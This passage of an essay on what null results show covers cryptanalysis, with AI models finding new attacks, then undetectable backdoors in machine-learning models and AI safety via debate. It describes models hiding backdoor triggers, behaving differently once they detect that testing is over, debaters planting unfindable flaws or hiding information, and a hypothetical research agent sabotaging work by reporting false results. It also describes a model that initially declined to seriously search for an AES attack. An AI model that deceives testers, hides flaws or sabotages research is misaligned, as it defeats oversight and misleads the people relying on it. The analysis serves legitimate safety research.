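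Basing a scheme's security on a hard problem is still worthwhile because it lets cryptanalysts, the people who try to break ciphers, concentrate on one target. A hard problem usually takes a few lines to state, while a full scheme can fill a long specification, and dozens of schemes may depend on the same problem.

Failed attacks on cryptographic schemes are more informative than most failures, partly because a break is easy to check and earns the attacker a reputation. Designers also publish their specifications in full, so attackers don't have to work out the design first. The US standards agency, NIST, chooses many of its standards through open contests, in which each team has a reason to break its rivals' entries. Attackers can also measure their progress. ecdlp.live's *How fast can you break an elliptic curve?* provides a series of increasingly hard challenges for elliptic curves, the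 mathematical objects behind much of today's encryption. The easiest takes about 2^18 operations with the standard algorithm, and P-256, a widely used curve, takes 2^128. The easier challenges serve as positive controls for the known algorithm, but they can't measure anyone's chance of finding a better one.

False alarms also tend to be exposed quickly. In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen announced an efficient quantum algorithm for problems about lattices, the regular grids of points that underlie many newer schemes. Chen withdrew the claim within about ten days, after someone found a bug (Aaronson 2024, *That IACR preprint*). Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services submitted a related claim on August 3, 2026 (fprox, *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*). Less than two weeks later, Bernstein (2026) pointed to a computer-checked proof by three other researchers that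 the resources Simon's algorithm needs grow exponentially after all.

Sandbagging is seldom a worry in cryptography, because a researcher who finds an attack gains by publishing before a rival does, and a cover-up would work only if everyone else able to find the attack also kept quiet. Intelligence agencies are the exception. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM disclosed that the designers of the Data Encryption Standard, the main US cipher of its time, had known by 1974 of a powerful technique called differential cryptanalysis. IBM had kept it secret after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA). Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the technique and published it around 1990. So for about sixteen years, the public record of failed attacks on ciphers was little evidence of what the NSA could do.

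### Schemes that fell

Three well-studied schemes have failed badly since 2018.

| Scheme | Published | Broken | Cost of the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCB2 | 2004 | 2018, after 14 years | One requested encryption and almost no computing |
| Rainbow | 2005 | February 2022, after 17 years | About 53 hours on a laptop |
| SIDH, the basis of SIKE | 2011 | July 2022, after 11 years | About an hour on one processor core |

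The last two figures are for the smallest sizes that the designers had proposed for real use. SIKE was a method for agreeing on secret keys, meant to withstand quantum computers, and NIST had advanced it to a fourth round of review earlier in the month it was broken. Microsoft had offered $50,000 for breaking a reduced version. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke that version in minutes, using a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. The geometry they needed had been available throughout SIDH's eleven years, but apparently too few of the people attacking the scheme knew it. More years of the same search would therefore have added little evidence that the scheme was secure.

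SIKE's security proof was valid, but it assumed the hardness of a special problem in which the attacker gets some extra information about a secret map between two elliptic curves. That problem turned out to be easy, while the more general problem without the extra information was not solved. Something similar happened to Rainbow, a signature scheme that had reached the final round of a NIST contest. Its designers had added layers to an older scheme called Oil and Vinegar to make it more efficient. In *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (2022), Ward Beullens exploited the added structure, but his attack did not break the older scheme.

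OCB2, a method for encrypting and authenticating long messages with a block cipher such as AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), became an international standard in 2009. Phillip Rogaway, a leading figure in provable security, had published a proof that breaking OCB2 would mean breaking the underlying block cipher. But the proof applied a general result to a case that didn't meet the result's conditions. In 2018, Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found a way to forge messages, and within weeks other researchers had extended the attack to reading encrypted messages. The attacks did not break AES itself. Confidence in the proof had also rested on a failure to find flaws, since readers had reported no error in 14 years, though it is unknown how many of them had checked every step.

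Such errors between the assumption and the finished scheme seem to be common in less famous work. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to examine published constructions and reported failures in eight of them, all in what was built on the hardness assumption rather than in the assumption itself. One was a commitment scheme, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, whose sender could open it to reveal any message. Naskrecki found no attack on three other targets.

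A scheme with a correct proof from a true assumption can still be open to attacks outside the game. The challenger in the encryption game reveals only encrypted text, but a real device also takes time and draws power, and an attacker can measure both. Attacks that use such leaks are called *side-channel attacks*. Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that timing alone could reveal secret keys in common systems. Programmers also make mistakes when they turn a specification into code. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the old OpenBSD bug, found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, all due to programming errors rather than faulty mathematics.

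### The dispute over provable security

In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007, first circulated in 2004), Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes made the best-known case against taking security proofs at face value. They argued that the word "proof" suggests far more certainty than a conditional theorem can give, that practitioners often cite a loose reduction but choose key sizes as if it were tight, and that few people check long proofs carefully. One of their examples was OAEP, an RSA encryption method that Mihir Bellare and Rogaway published in 1994. Victor Shoup found a gap in its proof in 2001, when the method was already in standards. Other researchers repaired the proof for RSA, but with a looser reduction.

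The theorist Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that the critics had made basic philosophical errors and misunderstood the purpose of theoretical research. *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* (2007), a textbook by Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell, offers a more constructive defence. They grant that a proof is only as relevant as its definition and its assumption. But to break a scheme with a correct proof, an attacker has to exploit a flaw in one or the other, so reviewers know where to look, whereas the weakness in a scheme without a proof could be anywhere.

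OCB2 was broken long after both sides had made their arguments, and the break strengthens Koblitz and Menezes's point about checking. Their complaint about tightness also seems arithmetically right to me, since a guarantee of 2^88 is weaker than one of 2^128. On the larger question, the record favours the defenders. None of the three schemes in the table had a correct reduction to a long-studied problem that turned out to be easy. OCB2's reduction was wrong, SIKE relied on a special problem, and Rainbow had no reduction to a standard hard problem. In 2026, however, AI systems began to weaken some of the long-studied problems themselves.

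### When AI systems join the search

The first prominent target was HAWK, a signature scheme that had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a NIST contest. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The person supervising it was not an expert in lattice cryptography. The attack uses a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Earlier work had proved that finding such a symmetry would help an attacker, so experts knew what to look for but had not found it.

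The damage depends on key size. For HAWK-256, a small version for testing, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, puts HAWK-512 at no more than 108 bits of security, and possibly as low as 81, down from a target of 128. An attack on HAWK-512 would be impractical at either figure. But HAWK's appeal was its small keys, and Anthropic estimates that they would have to double in size to restore the original security. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK from the contest.

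AES held up far better. It scrambles data in 10 rounds, and cryptanalysts attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much margin is left. On a 7-round version, Mythos Preview made the best attack of its type 200 to 800 times faster. That attack still requires 2^105 chosen messages, far too many to be practical. Aumasson suggests that the model's failure to find a stronger attack may be the more significant result.

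Anthropic's account of the search gives a reason to be cautious about that null result. At first the model would not seriously attempt the problem. It reported that it had found nothing on AES "because there's nothing easy to find" in such a heavily studied cipher. It found the improved attack only after a researcher had repeatedly told it to look for new ideas. Had the researcher stopped after the first runs, the record would have shown one more failed attack on AES, even though those runs had almost no chance of detecting a flaw. The model's early failures were hardly independent of the human ones, because it had been discouraged from searching by the fact that people had found nothing.

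The effect of past scrutiny is still visible in these results. LEA, a lightweight cipher with 24 rounds, has received much less attention than AES. The best published attack on 13 of its rounds took 2^86 operations, far too many to carry out, and Mythos Preview developed one that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The model's improvement against a reduced form of AES, the most-studied cipher, was much smaller, a factor of several hundred. Two examples that a company chose to publish can't establish a trend, but they fit the idea that years of expert attention remove weaknesses.

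Age alone is weaker evidence of security than it seemed. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic puzzle, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers derived many conditional results from it. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both announced refutations on October 26, 2026. Szeider points out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that every lower bound that assumed the hypothesis lost its support. He also calculated that OpenAI's algorithm beats trying every possibility only if the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, so it will never solve a real one faster.

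Other researchers soon applied the idea to cryptography. kjfriedo reports in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* that a team in Bochum posted an algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) did the same for some lattice problems, but found no practical size at which the attack would be useful. ChatGPT wrote that derivation under a cryptographer's prompting.

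The most important case so far is that of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Their security proofs assume the hardness of problems about *module lattices*, whose extra algebraic structure keeps keys small. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for such problems, which unreleased Claude models had found. For a lattice of degree *n* and a fixed number of components, it runs in time about *n*^(log *n*), which is barely more than polynomial. Cryptographers had expected exponential growth. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) concluded that nobody could still consider these problems hard for quantum computers. He recalled asking in 2022 why the standards didn't use less structured lattices and accept larger keys.

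The standards are not broken, however. They use degrees of only 256, and the attack becomes useful only at extremely large degrees. Ryan (2026) makes this point in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* about the wider family of standards, which use degrees up to 1,024. CIRG, a group of cryptographers formed to review such discoveries, estimates in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that attacking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still infeasible. The budget claim for today's keys therefore still holds, but the claim about how security grows with degree does not. CIRG expects the attack to improve and cannot say whether the improvements will ever matter in practice.

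In the same statement, CIRG drew a careful conclusion from a null result. Anthropic had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. CIRG counted this, together with new theoretical results, as "meaningful evidence" for the security of unstructured lattices against quantum computers. It also asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. Without those details, outsiders see only a company's successes and can't tell whether a system that no AI model has broken withstood a month of determined attack or was never tested.

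Elliptic curves may be the next to be weakened. In early December 2026 the NSA advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, citing "recent discoveries" that affect systems now in use. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang 2026) identifies those systems as elliptic curves. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary 2026) reports that companies including Amazon, Apple and OpenAI also urged a fast move. The details are not public, but *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth 2026) mentions a rumoured attack in which the number of operations grows as the cube root of the size of the curve, rather than the square root as in the best known method. Attacking a 256-bit curve would then take about 2^85 operations instead of 2^128, which is still an enormous amount of computation but perhaps not beyond a government.

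Wang suspects that the NSA has known of the weakness since 2015, when it stopped approving 256-bit curves for secret material, and spoke up only because AI models could now find it too. This is speculation, and a wish for a larger safety margin would explain the 2015 decision equally well. If Wang is right, the public null result on elliptic curves was misleading for at least eleven years, as the one on differential cryptanalysis had been. AI models would make such secrets harder to keep, because an agency can't rely on outsiders lacking the talent to find the same flaws.

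### What AI safety claims usually lack

Cryptographers could respond to these shocks in an orderly way partly because everyone agreed on which problem had become easier, at which sizes, and for what kind of computer. Claims about the safety of AI models rarely allow such agreement, because they seldom define a break precisely. The coin toss in the encryption game settles whether the adversary won, but no comparable test settles whether a reported jailbreak counts as a break, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed.

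AI safety claims also tend to lack a reduction to a simpler assumption, with exceptions such as complexity theorems about debate and backdoors whose concealment rests on cryptographic assumptions. A new cipher with a sound reduction to a forty-year-old problem starts with forty years of failed attacks on that problem as evidence. But nobody has shown that a person who could jailbreak a commercial model could also factor large numbers, or do anything else that experts have long tried and failed to do. The evidence for each AI safeguard therefore comes from attacks on that safeguard and its close relatives, which may amount to a few thousand hours.

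## Can a flaw exist that no feasible adversary could find?

A dishonest developer can hide a flaw using the same hard problems that cryptographers use to protect secrets. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor in it that no efficient tester can detect. A *backdoor* is a planted mechanism that changes the model's behaviour on inputs with a secret trigger and leaves it normal on all others.

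"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on a sample of applications. But the company could still sell customers instructions for altering an application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model always approves it. The adversary trying to find the flaw is the bank, not the dishonest company.

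### Testers who can only ask questions

The first of their two constructions works for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a signature checker that runs alongside the original model and treats part of each input as a possible signature on the rest. The signature is almost never valid, so the original model's answer almost always stands. When the signature is valid, the checker replaces that answer with whatever the trainer wants.

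The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Even an efficient tester who can query both the original model and the backdoored one has a negligible chance of finding an input on which they differ. Seeing existing triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones.

This guarantee applies to testers who see only the model's answers. Someone who read the model's code still couldn't produce a trigger, but might well notice the signature checker, which the construction does not hide.

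### Testers who can read the weights

The second construction hides the backdoor from testers who see everything, including the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it computes). No efficient program can do noticeably better than guessing at whether the honest or the dishonest training algorithm produced the model.

But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer built from random numbers. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with those random numbers. For one kind, the proof assumes that certain problems on arbitrary lattices are hard. The quantum algorithm that Anthropic published applies to module lattices, so it doesn't directly threaten this assumption. For the other kind, the proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard, which means it is hard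 to find a faint pattern that affects only a few coordinates of noisy data.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out a weakness in the lattice version. Someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger ways to fool the model than the key provides. The construction therefore hides the tampering without giving the trainer a power that others lack, and a tester who looked for inputs that fool the model could find them.

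Bogdanov and colleagues fixed this for a class of deep networks. The first layer must compress the input with a random matrix that training doesn't change, the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. The holder of the key can then change any input substantially while barely changing the output, which could let a forged input pass for a genuine one. Without the key, finding any pair of substantially different inputs with nearly the same output is infeasible if standard lattice problems are hard. Even a tester with unlimited computing power can do only slightly better than chance at telling whether the trainer planted a backdoor, and this advantage shrinks as the first layer compresses more.

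Commercial language models don't meet these conditions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to language models, but only if honest developers also *obfuscate* their models as a final step, rewriting them to behave the same while hiding how they work. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far from practical.

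Two papers from May 2026 deal with more realistic networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* covers image classifiers that are already trained, but its proof compares the backdoored model with copies of a clean model with random noise added, not with the models that ordinary training produces. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* has no full proof for testers who see the weights, because nobody has characterised how the weights of trained networks are distributed. The same gap prevents a theorem about today's language models, since proving that a backdoored model looks like an honest one requires a mathematical description of honest models.

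### No flaw, or no findable flaw

If a backdoor is undetectable in this sense, every feasible search has almost the same chance of finding nothing in the backdoored model as in a clean one. Finding nothing therefore shouldn't change the estimated odds of a backdoor. If the bank initially thought there was a 1% chance that the company was dishonest, it should still think so after any amount of feasible testing.

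The bank can conclude only that the model has no findable flaw, which is a budget claim. Even that claim holds only for attackers without the key, since the company's customers can get their loans approved by paying its fee. A budget claim therefore has to specify what attackers know as well as what resources they have.

The distinction matters much less for an accidental flaw that nobody has a key to. If no efficient search can find the flaw, outside attackers can't find it, and ordinary users are very unlikely to run into it as long as their inputs resemble the tester's. Someone who only wants to know whether the model is safe to use therefore loses little by relying on the budget and rate claims, unless the hardness assumption fails or the model's use changes.

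A model might also have a hidden flaw that deployment itself triggers, without an accomplice. The Alignment Research Center's essay *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* considers a model that behaves well in training and badly once it notices clues that training is over. Testers would have to fake those clues convincingly. The trigger could also be very rare in their tests but common in use, so a failure rate measured in testing could be badly wrong. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that behavioural tests alone cannot establish that a model is aligned if it recognises the tests, and demonstrates the problem with a modified version of the open model Llama 3.

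### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A defender may not need to find the trigger in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who inspects each input as it arrives and decides whether it is a trigger. They define success by a game:

1. The attacker picks an honest function, which answers 0 or 1, and a distribution of inputs.
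2. A referee draws the trigger at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function of the same class. It must give the wrong answer on the trigger, but may differ from the honest function on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The random draw of the trigger in step 2 makes defence possible. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that differ on a few inputs and call either one the honest version, and the defender could not tell which one was honest.

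If computing power is unlimited, the result depends on the *VC dimension* of the class of functions, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters. The best defender's chance of losing is roughly proportional to *ε* times the VC dimension, up to a maximum of one half, which is no better than guessing. Defence is therefore reliable when *ε* is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

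The defender wins by training several new models on answers from the suspect function and taking a majority vote of their outputs on the input in question. Suppose *ε* is one in a million. Each new model can then be trained on 200,000 random inputs with at most a 20% chance that the sample includes any input on which the two functions differ. Most of the new models are therefore trained only on answers that the two functions share, so if the majority disagrees with the suspect function, the input is probably the trigger. This method requires 200,000 examples to be enough to learn the function, which depends on the VC dimension.

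Christiano and colleagues proved that, with realistic computing power, a defender can protect any class of functions that is efficiently learnable. Defence is sometimes easier than learning. In a small decision tree with uniformly random inputs, for example, the defender only has to check whether an input reaches an unusually deep leaf, because a change that affects very few inputs has to be deep in the tree.

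Polynomial-size Boolean circuits are about as expressive as neural networks. If strong obfuscation is possible and certain other cryptographic assumptions hold, an attacker can hide a backdoor in such a circuit so well that an efficient defender does hardly better than guessing, even when given the trigger.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

To explain how a user might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares the process to washing hands without first checking for germs. The paper credits this analogy to Or Zamir.

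The underlying idea dates from the 1980s. Suppose a program for adding two numbers (on a clock face, so that large sums wrap around) is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, uses the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then uses it again to add the two results. The three results are all correct more than half the time. If the user repeats this with new random values of *u* and takes the most common final sum, that sum is almost certainly correct, even if the program gets *x* + *y* wrong when computing it directly.

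Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues adapted this to models whose correct answers lie close to a linear function. The user picks two random points on a straight line through the input, gets the model's answers there, and extrapolates to the input. The user repeats this several times and takes the median. A malicious trainer could corrupt every answer near one chosen input, but not the answers at most random points, because that would ruin the model's average accuracy, which the user can easily check. However, small errors can grow in proportion to the number of input dimensions, or somewhat more slowly if the noise in the correct answers is harmless.

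These proofs hold even if the trainer is dishonest, but they require strong assumptions about the task. The correct answers must be close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function from a family that includes shallow decision trees, and the user must know how the inputs are distributed. Nobody has shown that correct answers to questions in English have any such structure, so the method offers no guarantee for language models.

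Other ways of removing hidden backdoors can also fail. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proposed averaging a model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input. This works only if the alterations are larger than the change needed to trigger the backdoor, and an attacker who knows their size can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. Further training may not remove the backdoor either. The same researchers proved that anyone can convert a network into one that is a layer deeper, computes the same function, and does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method.

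A customer could also supply the random numbers for training and demand a proof that the company used them. That would block the tampering in the 2022 construction, but it suits only customers who can specify the whole training procedure and need only someone else's computers.

### Does ordinary training produce such flaws?

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives one argument that only a deliberate designer could produce such a flaw. In most published backdoor attacks on language models, the attacker *poisons* the training data by adding examples that pair a trigger with a bad response. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule for which inputs count as triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could reconstruct the rule by running the same training. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoned labels to install a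 rule that is too hard to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the key was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn. The undetectable backdoors described above avoid this limit because their designers tamper with the random numbers or choose the function directly.

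However, Kaneko's defender starts with labelled examples of the trigger, which a tester with a null result doesn't have. The theorem is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that one exists, so it can't by itself make a null result more convincing.

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) provides better evidence that testers can find ordinary poisoned backdoors. It studies models that generate text by filling in blanks, and its detection method looks for words with a suspiciously large influence on the answer. Across 40 poisoned settings, the method had an average detection rate of 99.3% with 5% false alarms, and retraining with the identified trigger then cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 1%. The best older defence that the researchers adapted for comparison detected only 54.8%. However, the 40 settings covered just two kinds of attack, and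 neither was cryptographically hidden.

Bogdanov and colleagues also proved that unfindable flaws can occur without a designer. Honestly trained networks in their class also contain pairs of very different inputs with almost identical outputs, and no efficient algorithm can find these pairs if the lattice problems are hard. The flaws come from the random first layer, so they are present before training begins. But nobody has a secret key for finding them, and two inputs having almost the same output is very different from a hidden tendency to cause harm.

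ARC takes a position between the two views. It thinks ordinary training is "rather unlikely" to produce anything as precise as the cryptographic constructions. But it finds a looser kind of obfuscation in trained networks much more plausible, since researchers still struggle to understand how most networks work.

ARC also doubts that the voting defence would catch a deceptive model. The condition on *ε* would probably hold, because training would have removed frequent bad behaviour. But the trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning instead of a random draw, and new models trained in the same way might also be deceptive.

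The evidence so far suggests that a dangerous flaw could escape every efficient search only if someone designed it to. This is limited reassurance, because real testers run just a few of those searches and can miss flaws that nobody hid. Fuzzers and reviewers missed the accidental FFmpeg vulnerability for 16 years. However, developers have an advantage over the defenders in these theorems because they can observe the whole training process as well as the finished model. ARC notes that in its impossibility proof, a defender with the secret key used to build the backdoor could easily spot the trigger. It suggests that information about how a model was trained might likewise expose deception hidden in the finished model.

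## In a debate, does an unrefuted answer have to be true?

In the theorems about backdoors, whoever hides the flaw holds a key that the tester lacks. Debate is an attempt to make the contest more even. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that when an AI model gives an answer that people can't easily check, a second model of equal ability should attack it. Their game has four rules:

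1. Two models see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A judge, who may know much less than either model, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. One model's gain is the other's loss.

Developers would have both models play this game many times and train them to win. After training, developers could skip the debate and use the answers directly. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the best way to win is to give true answers. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

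In one example, two models debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The judge could have felt sure after Bob's first answer or Alice's objection and been wrong, so the debate ends only when one model concedes that nothing it could add would change the judge's mind. The judge then relies on a null result, namely that a strong adversary looked for another objection and found none.

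### Why one line of argument can be enough

A debate stays short because it follows a single line of argument. Irving and colleagues explain why this can work using the example of counting primes. There are six primes between 0 and 15. Suppose Alice claims there are seven, and whenever Bob disputes a count, she has to defend it by splitting the range in half.

| Disputed claim | Alice's split | Bob disputes |
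|---|---|---|
| 7 primes in 0–15 | 4 in 0–7 and 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 3 primes in 8–15 | 1 in 8–11 and 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 2 primes in 12–15 | 1 in 12–13 and 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 1 prime in 14–15 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up, sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and rules for Bob. Alice could have put the false count elsewhere, but if the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. If Alice had truthfully said six, Bob would have had no false half to dispute. A perfect Bob always chooses a false branch if there is one, so when the path ends in a true statement, the judge can also trust the branches nobody opened. A range of about a billion numbers would need only 30 rounds.

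All of this depends on Bob's skill. If Bob picked halves at random, it would reach the false statement about the number 15 in only one debate out of 16. With a billion numbers and one false statement, it would succeed about once in a billion debates. In nearly all the others, the judge would follow Alice's argument to the end and find no error.

Irving and colleagues generalise the idea with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program *H* that runs in polynomial time. Working alone, *H* can solve the problems in the class P. If one model supplies a solution for *H* to check, the class grows to NP. If Bob can reply, Alice wins when it has a statement that *H* accepts whatever Bob says next. Each further turn adds another "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀) to the condition for Alice to win on question *q*:

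∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …)

If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) note in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that with an added rule for cross-examination, debate can solve every problem in the larger class NEXP. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how many bits of the transcript a judge has to inspect, and concludes that very few are enough even for complex tasks.

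The PSPACE theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge never misapplies the rules. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect trained models to solve all of PSPACE.

### When both sides know there is an error and neither can find it

When debaters have limited computing power, a false answer can survive against an honest and capable opponent. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an example from Beth Barnes, who described the problem in 2020. Suppose a 600-digit number *x* is the product of two large random primes, but Alice claims that *x* is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and *x* into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of *x*.

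Bob knows that at least one of the ten claims is false, because a fast test shows that *x* is not prime without revealing its factors. But to know which range to dispute, Bob would have to factor *x*, which is infeasible with any publicly known method for ordinary computers. Bob can only guess, and after each guess Alice divides the range again. Alice doesn't know where the error is either. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate.

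The judge in this example could run the fast test. In messier subjects, Bob may have good reason to think a long argument is wrong but no quick way to show it. Bob's failure to name a false step is then almost no evidence that the argument is sound, since Bob would probably fail even if it were wrong. The judge can't fix this by ruling against Alice whenever Bob insists there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say that about any long argument.

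People in experiments have already produced obfuscated arguments without being prompted to. Training could make these arguments more common in models, because it rewards a model for any false argument that its opponent can't refute. A debater could thus learn to design hidden flaws, as someone building a backdoor does.

In doubly-efficient debate, an earlier remedy, Alice writes out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge. An honest debater can then always win efficiently, but the debate is no longer short.

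### Asking for probabilities instead of errors

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol called prover-estimator debate, in which Bob only has to say how likely each step is to be true and no longer has to find the false step.

1. Alice, the *prover*, says whether the main claim is true. Bob, the *estimator*, gives a probability that it is.
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
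3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. If they imply a different probability for the original claim, and Alice bet on the right direction, Alice gains in proportion to the difference and Bob loses as much. If Alice bet on the wrong direction, Alice pays Bob.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the two repeat steps 2 and 3 on it. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

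Alice also earns a reward at the start, which is larger on average if Bob thinks her answer is likely to be right. The stakes rise each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob in an inconsistency late in the debate recovers all her earlier losses.

Suppose Alice breaks a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false, which is consistent with believing the main claim is false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate for it is off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. Bob therefore leaves Alice almost nothing to win without having to find the flaw.

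The drawback is that a dishonest Bob could attack a sound argument by spreading small doubts over all its parts. The protocol therefore guarantees success only for *stable* arguments. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong. For example, suppose 200 out of 300 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most of them do. At least 50 of those 200 studies would have to be wrong for her claim to fail. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, her claim has at most a 4% chance of failing, even if the errors tend to occur together, so *ρ* is 4. For a proof with 100 steps that all have to be right, *ρ* is 100, because it could be certain that some step is wrong even if each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong.

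Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover can guarantee itself a minimum average reward against any estimator, however powerful, if it can answer every subclaim and has a stable way to divide up the question. They also proved that for every prover, some estimator with a bounded amount of extra computing power limits the prover's average reward to roughly that minimum times the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly. Only the first result needs stability, so when no stable argument exists, the protocol may reject a true answer but still doesn't reward false ones.

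The guarantees are about averages over many questions, so a single verdict can still be wrong. The bound on Bob's computing power grows more than eightfold with every extra subclaim per round, and with ten subclaims this factor alone exceeds a billion. The proof uses the true answers to construct Bob, so it shows that a good estimator exists but gives no practical way to build one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that judges may make systematic errors and that debaters might hide information in the subclaims. They suggest using computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims, where stability is least likely.

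The main theorem of an earlier preprint was wrong because of a faulty definition of stability. Three researchers, now co-authors of the paper, found and fixed the error.

So far there is little evidence that models can learn to play this game. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models as prover and estimator on questions about long texts. The prover's behaviour barely changed, its subclaims often had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn. Their experiment can't establish that, because most of the runs used a model with only a billion parameters, the debates were shallow, and the AI models that supplied the "true" answers were unreliable. They also trained the estimator to match those answers instead of using the game's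 own reward.

### What a safety case based on debate would have to show

Even a perfect protocol would leave open whether a particular trained model is honest. Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, therefore sketched the safety case that a developer would have to make. They imagine a somewhat superhuman AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The sketch rests on four key claims:

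1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate global equilibrium of the game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent's answers are wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a set limit during deployment, because debate training continues throughout.
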